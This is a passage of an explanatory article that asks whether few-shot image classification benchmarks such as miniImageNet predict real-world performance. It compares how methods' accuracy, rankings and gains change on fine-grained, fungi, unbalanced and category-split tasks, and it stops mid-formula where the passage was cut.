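# Do few-shot benchmark results such as those on miniImageNet carry over to real recognition tasks?

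## How does the miniImageNet benchmark work, and what does its score measure?

Few-shot image classification means recognising new kinds of things in pictures from only a handful of labelled examples of each. Deep neural networks usually need hundreds or thousands of labelled pictures per class, and often nobody has that many, for example because an animal is rare or because only busy specialists can label the images. Researchers compare few-shot methods on shared test collections called benchmarks. The best known is miniImageNet, which dates from 2016 and is a small extract from ImageNet, a very large public collection of labelled photographs.

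A method's result on miniImageNet is a single percentage. How the benchmark produces that percentage determines whether a score of 60% means the system would get three in five pictures right after seeing a few examples of any kind of object.

### One task, start to finish

The benchmark consists of many small classification problems called tasks, or episodes in many papers. The most common form is the 5-way 1-shot task, which has five classes and one labelled picture of each.

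An evaluation script picks five classes at random from twenty that were not used in training, say golden retriever, school bus, ant, vase and trifle (the dessert). It then picks one photograph of each. These five labelled photographs, called the support set, are the only examples the system gets to learn the new classes from. The script also picks more photographs of the same five classes, usually between 10 and 16 of each, and withholds their labels. These are the query set. The system has to assign each query photograph to one of the five classes, and the right answer is always among them.

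With 15 queries for each of the five classes, the system gives 75 answers, and the share it gets right is its accuracy on the task. Random guessing averages 20%, or 1/N for a task with N classes. The script then discards the task and draws another. The new task may include ant again, alongside malamute and hourglass, but the system starts it from the same state as it started the previous one. A 5-way 5-shot task differs only in having five support pictures per class instead of one.

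Before the test, researchers train the system on other classes, called the base classes, with hundreds of labelled pictures of each. The classes in the test tasks are called the novel classes. For these tasks, the system mostly reuses its backbone, the neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Researchers hope that features useful for telling the base classes apart will also separate the novel ones.

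### The pictures

In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) built miniImageNet because experiments on all of ImageNet took a lot of engineering and many machines. They chose 100 ImageNet classes at random, took 600 photographs of each and shrank them to 84 by 84 pixels. The 60,000 images fit in a computer's memory, which suited quick experiments. They trained on 80 classes and tested on the other 20.

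Almost all later work has used a different version, which Ravi and Larochelle (2017) introduced in *Optimization as a Model for Few-Shot Learning*. It has 64 classes for training, 16 for validation (choosing settings and deciding when to stop training) and 20 for testing. The 100 classes themselves also differ from those in the 2016 version, as Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) point out in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Strictly speaking, the scores in the 2016 paper and the scores in later ones come from different tests with the same name.

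Bennequin, Tami and colleagues (2022) list the twenty test classes of the standard version in *Few-Shot Image Classification Benchmarks are Too Far From Reality*. Nine are animals: dalmatian, malamute, golden retriever, African hunting dog, black-footed ferret, lion, king crab, ant and nematode (a kind of worm). The other eleven are vase, mixing bowl, hourglass, crate, electric guitar, cuirass (a piece of body armour), school bus, bookshop, theater curtain, scoreboard and trifle. They note that the classes are too varied to make a task from five closely similar ones.

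Five classes can be chosen from twenty in only 15,504 ways. Each class appears in a quarter of all tasks, and any given pair of classes appears together in one task out of 19. The rest of the variety comes from the photographs. With 600 per class, each choice of five classes allows 600⁵ different 1-shot support sets, or about 78 trillion. Tasks therefore almost never repeat, although they all draw on the same 12,000 photographs.

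Three other benchmarks come up often beside miniImageNet:

- **Omniglot** is older and consists of handwriting: 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Researchers usually count each character turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees as a further class, which gives 6,492.
- **CIFAR-FS** comes from Bertinetto, Torr and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers*. They found Omniglot too easy by then and miniImageNet rather slow to train on, so they applied the miniImageNet recipe to CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny 32-by-32-pixel pictures.
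- **tieredImageNet** is a larger extract from ImageNet, with 608 classes in 34 broad categories. Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*, put 20 whole categories into training, 6 into validation and 8 into testing. In miniImageNet "pipe organ" is a training class and "electric guitar" a test class; in tieredImageNet all musical instruments stay on the same side.

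### How the methods learn from five pictures

Fine-tuning is the simplest approach. In the version that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe in *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, researchers first train a backbone and a classifier on the base classes, without splitting the training into small tasks. For each test task, they freeze the backbone and replace the classifier with a new one, which they train on the support set for 100 steps. Other versions also adjust the backbone.

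The remaining methods here are forms of meta-learning, which trains a system on small practice tasks. A script assembles these tasks from the base classes in the same way it later assembles test tasks from the novel classes. The system labels the queries in each practice task, and training adjusts the network based on its errors. Chen and colleagues ran 60,000 practice tasks for the 1-shot case. The idea goes back to Vinyals and colleagues, who stated the principle that "test and train conditions must match".

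Their own method, Matching Networks, compares a query with each support picture in turn. The network computes features for both, measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction (cosine similarity), and turns the similarities into weights that add up to one. The prediction is the weighted sum of the support labels,

ŷ = Σᵢ a(x, xᵢ) yᵢ

where x is the query, xᵢ a support picture, yᵢ its label and a(x, xᵢ) the weight. No part of the network changes when a new task comes along.

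Prototypical Networks, from Snell and colleagues, first boil each class down to one point. If f is the backbone and Sₖ the set of support pictures of class k, then the prototype of the class is the average of their features:

cₖ = (1/|Sₖ|) Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the pictures in Sₖ

The method then gives each class a probability that falls with the distance d between the query and the prototype:

p(y = k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

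Snell and colleagues mainly use the squared Euclidean distance for d. Suppose a query lies at squared distances 1, 3, 4, 4 and 6 from the five prototypes. The exponentials are about 0.368, 0.050, 0.018, 0.018 and 0.002, so the nearest class gets a probability of about 0.81. In a 1-shot task, each prototype is the features of a single picture, and the method is the same as Matching Networks with the same distance. Two seemingly minor choices gave Snell and colleagues much of their gain over Matching Networks. They used Euclidean distance instead of cosine, and their practice tasks had 20 or 30 classes instead of five.

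Relation Networks, described in *Learning to Compare* (2017), learn how to compare pictures instead of using a distance fixed in advance. A small second network takes the combined features of a query and a support picture and outputs a relation score between 0 and 1. Training pushes this score towards 1 for pairs from the same class and towards 0 for all others. When a class has several support pictures, the method adds up their features before the comparison.

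MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, drops the comparison of pictures and learns a good starting point for further training. Call the network's weights θ. On each practice task the method takes one or more small steps that reduce the error L on the support set; a single step gives

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_support(θ)

with α as the step size. It then checks the adjusted weights θ′ on the query set, and changes the original θ so that the adjusted version would have done better. After enough practice, a few steps from θ should suffice for any task of the kind it trained on. Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in a survey called *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, raise a doubt about this: one starting point may not serve a wide range of tasks, and the approach may work only when the tasks are fairly alike. On miniImageNet they are.

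### What the percentage is an average of

No single task decides a score. Researchers draw many and average the accuracies. Snell and colleagues used 600 test tasks on miniImageNet and Bertinetto and colleagues 10,000. In both cases the average is an estimate of

A(m, p) = E[acc(m, T)], with T drawn from p(T)

Here m is the method, acc(m, T) is its accuracy on task T, and E is the expected value, the average over infinitely many draws. The task family, p(T), is the distribution that determines which tasks can come up and how often. Hospedales and colleagues define meta-learning in the same form, but with an error to minimise instead of an accuracy.

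To sample a task from miniImageNet's p(T), one draws five of the twenty test classes uniformly at random, then draws photographs of each class in the same way. Every task therefore consists of small ImageNet photographs from five classes, with equally many examples of each and no queries from outside those classes. Changing any of these conditions gives a different p(T), and the old average does not estimate accuracy under it.

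In 2017, Snell and colleagues reported a score of 49.42% for Prototypical Networks on 5-way 1-shot tasks. This means that a small network trained on those 64 base classes labelled an average of 49.42% of the queries correctly over 600 tasks drawn from those twenty test classes. The reported margin of ±0.78 points covers the chance variation from sampling 600 tasks of this kind, but not the effect of switching to a different kind of task.

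The margin also implies how much accuracy varies from task to task. A 95% margin of 0.78 points over 600 tasks implies a standard deviation of nearly 10 points, and the ±0.2 that Bertinetto and colleagues report over 10,000 tasks implies about the same. Some of that variation comes from chance in which photographs are drawn. Still, a method that averages 49% will quite often score under 40% on one task and around 60% on another, even among tasks as similar as these.

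Early scores rose slowly. Vinyals and colleagues reached 46.6% on 1-shot tasks in 2016, on their own version of the data, where comparing raw pixels gave 23.0%. Bertinetto and colleagues reached 51.9% in 2018. Both groups used small networks trained from scratch on the base classes, and systems built on large pretrained models have since scored much higher.

Meta-learning methods are not only scored on one family of tasks but also trained on it. *Learning from Few Examples* (Parnami and Lee, 2022) formally defines the training and test tasks as coming from the same distribution of tasks, p(T). MiniImageNet follows this definition as closely as it can while keeping the classes separate. Its training tasks have the same format, picture size and source of photographs as its test tasks, so the score measures how well a method does in the conditions it trained for. When they introduced the benchmark,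 Vinyals and colleagues wrote that their model would stop working as the test tasks moved far away from the training tasks.

### The case against the benchmark, and the case for it

Hospedales and colleagues argue that the standard few-shot benchmarks have a narrow distribution of tasks, p(T), so performance on them does not reflect performance on real few-shot problems. In miniImageNet, for example, they say that switching between different kinds of animal photo "is not a strong test of generalization". They want benchmarks to include satellite, medical, agricultural and underwater images, and also to test what happens when the kind of image changes between training and testing. They report that meta-learning methods often lose a great deal of accuracy under such a change.

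They connect this to a failure they call meta-overfitting, in which a system learns a way of learning that fits its practice tasks too closely. This is more likely when there are few practice tasks. Testing on new pictures reveals ordinary overfitting, but miniImageNet can't reveal overfitting to a family of tasks because all its tasks come from the same family.

The animal example is a little unfair, because only 126 of the 15,504 possible sets of test classes, less than 1%, consist entirely of animals. The usual task mixes a couple of animals with objects such as crates and vases. I doubt this extra variety makes much difference, because the images are all small colour photographs from one collection, and very little besides the classes changes from task to task.

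Such a benchmark is still useful, in large part because it runs quickly. Bertinetto and colleagues timed 10,000 5-way 1-shot tasks on a single gaming graphics card. Prototypical Networks took 24 seconds and MAML took 6 minutes 35 seconds. At these speeds a student can try dozens of ideas in a week, which matters because most ideas fail.

The uniformity is useful too. When every task has the same numbers of classes and examples, and two methods share a backbone and a training set, a difference between their scores has few possible explanations apart from the methods. If the tasks included ten kinds of image and varying numbers of examples, it would be much harder to say why one method won. In principle, the shared split also lets researchers compare a new result with old ones without repeating the old experiments. But Chen and colleagues complain that papers differed so much in their implementation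 details that fair comparison was difficult, and that some had run the simple baselines without standard measures that would have raised the baselines' scores. Even Bennequin and colleagues, who criticize these benchmarks, grant that the fixed format made sense in the early years of the field.

Most of this defence is compatible with the objection. A narrow, controlled test that takes little compute is good for finding out whether a change to a method has any effect. Hospedales and colleagues object to inferring real-world performance from the score, and the test's low compute requirements and tight control don't support that inference.

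### Three things that might carry over

"Do the results carry over?" can mean several things, and the answers may differ. Let p be the benchmark's family of tasks and q the family of tasks that someone needs solved.

*Accuracy* carries over if A(m, q) is close to A(m, p), for example if a method that scores 60% on the benchmark also scores about 60% on the real task. Anyone deciding whether a system is good enough to rely on needs accuracy to carry over.

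The *ranking* carries over if the methods that do best on p also do best on q. This is a much weaker condition than the scores carrying over, since every method could lose 30 points on the new images and the order could stay the same. An engineer picking one method from a list needs only the order.

An *improvement* carries over if the gain of a new method m over an old method n, A(m, p) − A(n, p), is about the same size on q. A ranking can stay the same while the gain shrinks from five points to a tenth of a point, which hardly justifies replacing a working system.

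In the paper that introduced miniImageNet, Vinyals and colleagues also tested Matching Networks on the full-size ImageNet. They compared it with a simpler method, which took features from Inception, a strong image classifier of the time, and picked the most similar support picture. They first held out 118 random classes and ran 5-way 1-shot tasks on them. Matching Networks got 93.2% and the simpler method 87.6%. Then they held out all 118 dog classes instead and ran the same kind of task on dogs alone. Matching Networks fell to 58.8% and the simpler method to 59.8%. They guessed that accuracy fell because the practice tasks had mixed classes at random, while the dog tasks required telling similar classes apart.

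The other test used systems trained on Omniglot's handwritten characters and applied them, without further training, to MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with ten classes and one example of each. Matching Networks got 72%, another type of network 70% and an ordinary classifier's features about 63%. On Omniglot's own 20-way 1-shot tasks, the same three had scored 93.8%, 88.0% and 69.5%. This time the ranking stayed the same, but Matching Networks' accuracy still fell by more than 20 points, although choosing among ten classes should be easier than choosing among twenty. Its lead over the ordinary classifier shrank from 24 points to about 9.

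## How do benchmark tasks differ from the recognition tasks people need solved?

Vinyals and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply on tasks made up entirely of dogs. In the experience of Bennequin and colleagues, businesses often have tasks like that, where the classes closely resemble each other. Two of them work at the French company Sicara, where their team's industrial jobs over three years included finding a tool in a merchant's catalogue, identifying a floor to make recycling easier, recognising the dishes in a cafeteria given the day's menu, and finding the reference of a printed circuit board.

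These were all few-shot problems, since some or all of the classes had only one to five example pictures, but there were many classes and they were similar to one another. The team could not use the published benchmarks to choose a method, because benchmark tasks mostly involve telling apart things that nobody confuses. Their example of a typical task has the classes bathtub, cabbage, pizza, cardoon (a relative of the artichoke) and schipperke (a small dog).

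Four jobs from one team don't show how common such problems are, and some useful tasks do have very different classes. For example, a machine that sorts household rubbish has to separate bottles from banana skins. Still, a benchmark with almost no fine-grained tasks can't help anyone who has a fine-grained task to solve. Benchmark tasks are also unusual in having five classes with equal numbers of pictures for each.

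### Measuring how similar the classes are

Since miniImageNet allows no fine-grained tasks, Bennequin and colleagues worked with the 160 test classes of tieredImageNet. They measured similarity with WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy, from "entity" at the top down to particular breeds of dog. For two classes c₁ and c₂, let a be their nearest common ancestor in the hierarchy, and let |c| be the number of pictures in the dataset that fall under c. The Jiang-Conrath distance is

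D(c₁, c₂) = 2 ln|a| − ln|c₁| − ln|c₂|

The distance between two classes is small when their nearest common ancestor covers few pictures, as with two breeds of dog, and large when that ancestor is near the top of the hierarchy.

If every class has s pictures and the common ancestor of two classes covers m classes, the ancestor covers ms pictures and the distance between the two classes is 2 ln(ms) − 2 ln s = 2 ln m. Two classes from a family of ten are 2 ln 10 ≈ 4.6 apart, a squared distance of about 21. Two classes whose only common ancestor covers all 160 classes are about 10.2 apart, a squared distance of about 103.

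The coarsity of a task is the average squared distance between its classes, taken over all pairs. A 5-way task has ten pairs. Its coarsity is about 21 if all five classes come from one family of ten and are related only at the top of that family, and about 103 if no two of them are related below the top of the hierarchy.

When Bennequin and colleagues drew tasks in the usual way, with every class equally likely, the median coarsity was 85.1. A task would have that coarsity if the closest shared ancestor of each pair of its classes in the class hierarchy covered about 100 of the 160 classes. Their example of a realistic task has a coarsity of 15.8, which corresponds to an ancestor covering about seven classes. No task that fine came up in the uniform draw, which is unsurprising because the 160 classes belong to 8 broad categories. If each category had 20 classes, only about one uniformly drawn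 task in 6,600 would stay inside a single category, and most of those would still be coarser than the example.

Coarsity is an average, so a task can have high coarsity and still contain two classes that are hard to tell apart. If two classes come from the same family of ten and every other pair meets only at the top of the hierarchy, the coarsity is still about 95, although the system may well confuse those two. Coarsity also measures how close classes are in meaning, not how alike they look. Bennequin and colleagues rely on a finding by Deselaers and Ferrari that classes closer in meaning also tend to look more alike on ImageNet.

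### What happens to scores on finer tasks

To make finer-grained tasks from the same pictures, Bennequin and colleagues changed the script to pick one class at random and then add others, with classes closer to those already in the task more likely to be chosen. Each class already picked multiplies a candidate's chance by exp(−αD), with α set to 0.383. In the equal-sized example above, this makes any given class from the same family of ten about eight times as likely to be added as a class related only at the top. Once the task has two members of the family, the factor is about 70. A separate penalty on frequently used classes keeps those with many close relatives from appearing too often.

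The resulting set of 5,000 tasks, called better-tieredImageNet, covers a wide range of coarsities. The team ran six methods on these tasks and on 5,000 uniformly drawn ones. All six used the same backbone, a ResNet12 network trained in the ordinary way on tieredImageNet's base classes.

Two of the methods, Prototypical Networks and fine-tuning, label each query on its own. The other four are transductive, meaning they use all the queries in a task together to label them. BD-CSPN, for example, starts from ordinary prototypes and improves them with the queries it labels with the highest confidence. The table gives the 1-shot accuracies in per cent, with results from tests on fungi in the last two columns.

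| Method | Uniform tasks | better-tieredImageNet | Finest quarter of better-tieredImageNet | Fungi, 5-way | Fungi, 100-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | 65.2 | 53.1 | 42.0 | 37.6 | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 70.0 | 56.6 | 44.6 | 47.0 | 9.7 |
| Transductive fine-tuning | 65.3 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.5 | 7.7 |
| BD-CSPN | 74.6 | 60.0 | 46.7 | 47.8 | 9.8 |
| TIM | 73.1 | 59.2 | 46.7 | 40.7 | 8.4 |
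| PT-MAP | 69.6 | 56.7 | 45.8 | 52.1 | 9.5 |

Accuracy did not carry over to the finer tasks. Every method lost 12 to 15 points on better-tieredImageNet, and 23 to 28 points on its finest quarter. The pictures, the backbone and the numbers of classes and examples were the same as before, so the choice of classes alone accounts for the fall. The earlier paper that introduced Meta-Dataset, a larger benchmark that samples its ImageNet classes by their place in the hierarchy, found no link between fineness and difficulty. In that study the number of classes varied along with the fineness, and Bennequin and colleagues say they found the link because they separated the two and used a more precise measure.

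The ranking did carry over. BD-CSPN and TIM were the top two methods in every quarter of the tasks, and Prototypical Networks and transductive fine-tuning were the bottom two. Only methods with nearly equal scores changed places.

The improvements only partly carried over. With one example per class, BD-CSPN's lead over Prototypical Networks shrank from 9.3 points on uniform tasks to 4.7 on the most fine-grained quarter. With five examples, TIM's lead stayed at 2.7 points.

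### Five fungi, then a hundred

The tieredImageNet test could only regroup familiar ImageNet classes. Bennequin and colleagues wanted a test closer to their industrial work, so they used Danish Fungi 2020, which has 295,938 pictures of 1,604 fungus species, none of which overlap with ImageNet. Any five of these species make a fairly fine-grained task, so the team drew the classes uniformly.

This time the order of the methods changed. With one example per class, TIM had beaten PT-MAP by 3.5 points on uniform tieredImageNet tasks, but PT-MAP beat TIM by more than 11 on 5-way fungi tasks. Plain fine-tuning had trailed TIM by 3 points on tieredImageNet but led it by 6 on fungi, so someone who picked TIM for a mushroom app because of its tieredImageNet score would have done better with fine-tuning. With five examples per class, PT-MAP went from the worst of the six methods on tieredImageNet (81.5%)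 to the best on fungi (66.8%), although BD-CSPN was within half a point of it.

The cause of the change is hard to identify because the fungi tests also used a different backbone, a ResNet18 pretrained on all of ImageNet. Features from two networks can differ in scale and spread, which may favour one method over another. Bennequin and colleagues also kept the settings fixed throughout to match the original implementations, rather than tuning each method for the new tasks. TIM may therefore have done poorly because of the fungi images, the backbone or TIM's settings. The exact cause hardly matters to someone choosing a method from a published ranking, since their backbone and images will usually both differ from the benchmark's.

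The team also built tasks with 100 species, because people identifying a mushroom rarely have only five species to choose from. The best accuracy was 9.75% with one example per species and 19.6% with five. The team calls this a "red flag" for using these methods in practice.

The features may be just as good in the 100-way task despite the drop from 52% to under 10%, because accuracy falls as the list of candidates grows. If a nearest-prototype method picks the wrong species out of five, it will still be wrong after 95 others are added, and some of its right answers may become wrong. Guessing gives 20% in a 5-way task and 1% in a 100-way task, so the best 1-shot method was 2.6 times as accurate as chance with five species and nearly ten times as accurate with a hundred. But a user who needs one name from the hundred will still get the wrong one more than nine times out of ten.

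A shortlist may be more useful than a single guess. In tasks with 100 candidate species, the best method's top five guesses included the right species 26% of the time with one example per species and 44% of the time with five examples per species.

The gap between the best and worst methods also shrank, from more than 14 points in 5-way 1-shot tasks to only 2 in 100-way tasks. PT-MAP had a clear lead in the 5-way tasks, but in the 100-way tasks PT-MAP, fine-tuning and BD-CSPN all scored between 9.5% and 9.8%. A 2-point gain is still sizeable relative to such low scores, but the 5-way results were a poor guide to which method would score highest in the 100-way tasks.

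In later work on fungi, *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024) tested many more classes: 2,427 rare species, each with at most four training observations submitted by the public. It compared each picture with the average features of each species, much as Prototypical Networks do, and only the choice of backbone made a large difference. CLIP, a general model trained on pictures with captions, scored 7.2%. DINOv2, a general model trained on pictures alone, scored 17.9%, and BioCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on living things, scored 21.8%. All three scores are far above chance, which is about 0.04%. BioCLIP's is more than double the best 100-way 1-shot score from two years earlier, with 24 times as many species to choose from. The comparison isn't quite fair, since many species had more than one example and BioCLIP may have been trained on some of them.

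*Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (Traore, Hervet and Couturier, 2025) reports that, on nearly the same data, averaged BioCLIP features alone were enough to include the right species among five guesses about 55% of the time. Accurate identification of fungi often requires a microscope, according to *Transfer Learning and Mixup for Fine-Grained Few-Shot Fungi Classification* (2025), so 100% accuracy from photographs is not a realistic expectation.

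### Methods that count on equal numbers of queries

In all of the tests by Bennequin and colleagues, including those on fungi, each class had exactly ten queries. Transductive methods, which look at the queries together, can exploit this balance, and two of the four in the table do. It makes no difference to a method that labels each picture on its own.

TIM, short for transductive information maximization, comes from Boudiaf, Masud and colleagues (2020), in *Transductive Information Maximization For Few-Shot Learning*. For each task, it adjusts a small classifier on top of a fixed backbone with three aims. The classifier should label the support pictures correctly, it should be confident about each query, and its predictions should be spread evenly over the classes. The last aim is there because the easiest way to be confident about every query is to put them all in the same class. The method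 measures the spread with the entropy of the average prediction,

H(p̂) = −Σₖ p̂ₖ ln p̂ₖ

where p̂ₖ is the share of the queries that the classifier assigns to class k. The entropy is highest when all the shares are equal. Boudiaf and colleagues reported gains of 2 to 5 points over the best earlier methods, and found that this term alone could add up to 10.

Suppose a task has 75 queries, with 45 in one class, 15 in another and 5 in each of the remaining three. The correct labelling has an entropy of 1.17. An even split, with 15 queries in each class, has an entropy of ln 5 ≈ 1.61, so this part of the objective favours the even split over the correct labelling.

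PT-MAP is stricter because it treats labelling as a matching problem in which every class must receive the same total share of the queries. If it gives 15 queries to each class in this example, at least 30 of the 45 in the largest class get a wrong label, and accuracy can't exceed 60% however good the features are.

Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*. Some of them were testing their own earlier method, TIM. They kept 75 queries per task but drew the shares of the five classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions that sum to one. The parameter *a* controls how even the shares are. Very large values give nearly equal shares, a value of 1 makes all combinations equally likely, and values below 1 often put most of the queries in one or two classes. They tested with *a*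 = 2, which gives each class 15 queries on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.

On 1-shot miniImageNet tasks with a ResNet18 backbone, PT-MAP's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.1%, and TIM's fell from 71.8% to 67.3%. SimpleShot, a much simpler method that assigns each query on its own to the nearest class average, scored 63.0%, with no significant change between the two kinds of task. PT-MAP therefore went from 14 points ahead of SimpleShot to 3 points behind. With five examples per class, it went from 5 points ahead to 13 points behind.

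Veilleux and colleagues improved TIM's figures by first adjusting the weight of its evenness term on unbalanced validation tasks. With the original settings, TIM lost about 18 points across the benchmarks. Over half of the transductive methods they tested did worse overall than methods that classify each query on its own. Even MAML lost 4 to 5 points in most settings, because its usual implementation rescales features with statistics from the whole query set.

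Classifying the queries as a group can still help. Veilleux and colleagues proposed a variant, α-TIM, that uses a different measure of entropy to allow for moderately uneven class shares. It scored 67.4% on the same unbalanced 1-shot tasks, 4.4 points more than SimpleShot. That gain is less than a third of PT-MAP's lead on balanced tasks.

These results also change how PT-MAP's win on 5-way fungi tasks should be interpreted. Its matching rule was correct for every one of those tasks because each species had ten queries. A basket of mushrooms from one wood would not have such an even mix of species. Bennequin and colleagues list the strict balance of their tasks as one of the remaining limitations.

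Some classes may not appear among the queries. Martin, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Few-Shot Query Sets*, point out that when people have a batch of unlabelled pictures, such as phone photos taken around the same time, it usually contains only a few classes, and the system doesn't know which ones. They built tasks with up to 227 possible classes, only a few of which occurred in the queries, and found that seven leading transductive methods lost accuracy. Their own method, PADDLE, penalises the use of many different labels in a batch.

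PADDLE's assumption can also be wrong. *Knowledge Fermentation* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) tested it on 14 image or text datasets. Each task included every class in its dataset, from 8 to 200 classes, and all of them appeared among the queries, mostly in similar numbers. With one example per class, PADDLE averaged 51.7%, slightly less than the 52.4% of a plain nearest-average rule, while TIM reached 62.6%.

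The ranking of the methods reversed when classes were missing from the unlabelled examples. With half of the classes missing, TIM fell to 40.1% and PADDLE scored 54.6%, while Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues' own method scored 57.0% when it ignored the unlabelled examples. With only 20 unlabelled examples for a whole task, which leaves many classes out, TIM scored 24.1% and PT-MAP 42.6%, while the method that ignored those examples scored 57.8%.

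These tests support the earlier findings, using modern pretrained networks as backbones. When the Dirichlet shares went from equal to very uneven (a = 0.5), TIM lost 21.9 points and PT-MAP lost 21.7. TIM was not retuned for the uneven tasks, so the relevant comparison is the 18-point loss that Veilleux and colleagues measured without retuning. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues were promoting their own method, which lost only 5.6 points. Their averages also combine images with text.

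Random proportions create an artificial imbalance that is not based on the batches real users submit. Flowers-102, one of the image collections, has a test set that is already unbalanced. On that set, TIM and PT-MAP scored about twenty points or more below the methods that ignore the query group, while α-TIM benefited from using the query group.

### Unequal numbers of labelled examples

Support sets outside benchmarks can also have more images of some classes than others. A merchant's catalogue might have nine photographs of a popular drill and one of an obscure clamp. But the merchant can choose a clear photograph of the clamp, whereas a benchmark samples its support images at random.

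Ochal, Patacchiola and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Learning with Class Imbalance*, measured how miniImageNet scores change when some classes have more labelled examples than others. They trained a small four-layer backbone in the standard way on 5-way 5-shot tasks. In the test tasks, each class had a random number of labelled examples between one and nine, with an average of five. They kept the queries balanced, which isolates the effect of the imbalance in labelled examples.

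Every method was less accurate on unbalanced tasks than on balanced ones, by between 4 and 17 points, and the ranking changed a great deal. Baseline++, a form of fine-tuning that compares features by cosine similarity, fell from first of the eleven systems, with 66.4%, to tenth, with 49.3%. Matching Networks rose from tenth to third, although their accuracy fell from 62.3% to 57.3%. They compare a query with each support picture separately, which may make them less sensitive to how many pictures each class has.

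Accuracy on the smallest classes was much lower than the averages suggest. In tasks whose five classes had one, three, five, seven and nine examples, fine-tuning recognised 90% of the queries from the largest class and almost none from the smallest. Prototypical Networks recognised 84% and 3% respectively. Such a system is useless for recognising the obscure clamp, even if its overall accuracy looks acceptable.

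Ochal and colleagues corrected the imbalance simply by copying pictures from the smaller classes until every class had as many as the largest, and altering the copies slightly, for example by cropping them. This brought Baseline++ from 49.3% back up to 62.9% and made it the best method again. Most of the change in the rankings on unbalanced tasks therefore came from leaving out a standard correction, and the ranking on balanced tasks was a better guide than it first appeared. Veilleux and colleagues note that the same correction isn't available for unbalanced queries, because nobody knows the class proportions among unlabelled pictures in advance.

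Training on unbalanced practice tasks was less reliable than copying pictures. Only five of the nine meta-learning systems improved significantly on tasks with random numbers of examples, although the principle that training should match testing implies that this training should have prepared the systems for unbalanced tests. The systems that improved also became less accurate on other tasks, especially balanced ones.

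## Does keeping test classes out of training make the test fair?

The benchmarks described so far are all class-disjoint, meaning that no class in the test tasks appears in training. This stops a system from scoring well on ants just because it trained on hundreds of labelled images of ants, unless its backbone comes from a large model whose pretraining data included ants.

A class-disjoint split only ensures that the training and test classes differ, though. In miniImageNet, both sets of classes come from the same collection, so their images share a size, a photographic style, and many backgrounds and textures. A backbone that learned to separate fur from grass in the training images can do the same in the test images.

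Some classes are also closely related. Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, point to house finch and robin, meerkat and ferret, and catamaran and yawl (both sailing boats). Of these six, only the ferret is a test class in the standard split, so the pairs mostly show how closely related some of the 100 classes are. But a random split doesn't keep related classes together, so the pipe organ ended up in training and the electric guitar in testing.

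A stricter rule is to make the split domain-disjoint, so that the training pictures are also of a different kind from the test pictures. If Y is a set of classes and P(X) the distribution of pictures, the two conditions are

class-disjoint: Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅

domain-disjoint: Y_train ∩ Y_test = ∅ and P_train(X) ≠ P_test(X)

The second condition doesn't specify how different the pictures must be. Greek letters and Egyptian hieroglyphs satisfy it, and so do Greek letters and photographs of dogs.

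### Splitting by category

To keep related classes together in tieredImageNet, Ren and colleagues split it by category and dropped every class that belonged to more than one category. Some overlap remains because they deliberately chose test categories at varying distances from the training ones. The test category "working dog", for example, is close to the training categories "hound" and "terrier", while the test category "geological formation" has no such close relative.

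In experiments by Ren and colleagues, Prototypical Networks did better on tieredImageNet than on miniImageNet, even though tieredImageNet's test classes are further from its training classes. The networks scored 46.5% against 43.6% in 1-shot tasks, and 66.2% against 59.1% in 5-shot tasks. TieredImageNet has 351 training classes and miniImageNet only 64, and the extra training data probably outweighed the greater distance. To isolate the effect of the split, one has to divide the same pictures in two ways.

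Arnold and Sha (2021) did this in *Embedding Adaptation is Still Needed for Few-Shot Learning* by redividing the classes of tieredImageNet at random. They also compared CIFAR-FS with FC100, a benchmark that uses the same 100 CIFAR classes but never splits any of their 20 superclasses between training and testing. *Few-Shot Classification with Feature Map Reconstruction Networks* (2020) has a similar pair of tests on 1,135 animal species from iNaturalist, a crowdsourced collection of wildlife pictures. One test divides the species at random. The other trains the system on mammals, birds, reptiles and other animals, then tests it on 354 species of insects and arachnids.

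The table gives the accuracy of Prototypical Networks on 5-way tasks, in per cent.

| Pictures | Random split, 1-shot | Split by category, 1-shot | Random split, 5-shot | Split by category, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 55.0 | 36.3 | 72.0 | 51.2 |
| tieredImageNet | 69.4 | 61.6 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| iNaturalist animals | 55.3 | 34.3 | 76.4 | 57.1 |

Splitting by category lowered accuracy by 5 to 21 points. Not all of that drop comes from the distance between training and test classes, because the split also makes the test classes more alike, and similar classes are harder to tell apart anyway. FC100 has only four test superclasses, so any five-class task must include at least two classes from the same superclass.

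The ranking changed much less than the accuracy. On iNaturalist, five methods ranked in the same order in both versions, with both one and five examples per class. The paper's own method, which tries to rebuild a query image's features from those of each class's support images, ranked first. Its 1-shot lead over Prototypical Networks grew from 7.1 points to 9.6.

However, categories are an imperfect guide to which classes look alike. When Arnold and Sha grouped ImageNet classes by their average features, traffic lights were close to theatres, apparently because pictures of both contain a lot of red. Orangutans and macaques were far apart, probably because their fur differs. So a split by meaning can still put similar-looking classes in both the training and test sets.

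### Making the split harder on purpose

For this reason, Arnold and Sha built a method that divides classes by their features instead of their names. It places two movable centres among the classes' average features, one for training and one for testing. Each centre gives every class y a probability, p_train(y) or p_test(y), that depends on the distance between them. The method then moves the centres to minimise

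J = −Σ log ½(p_train(y) + p_test(y)) + λ(D − R)²

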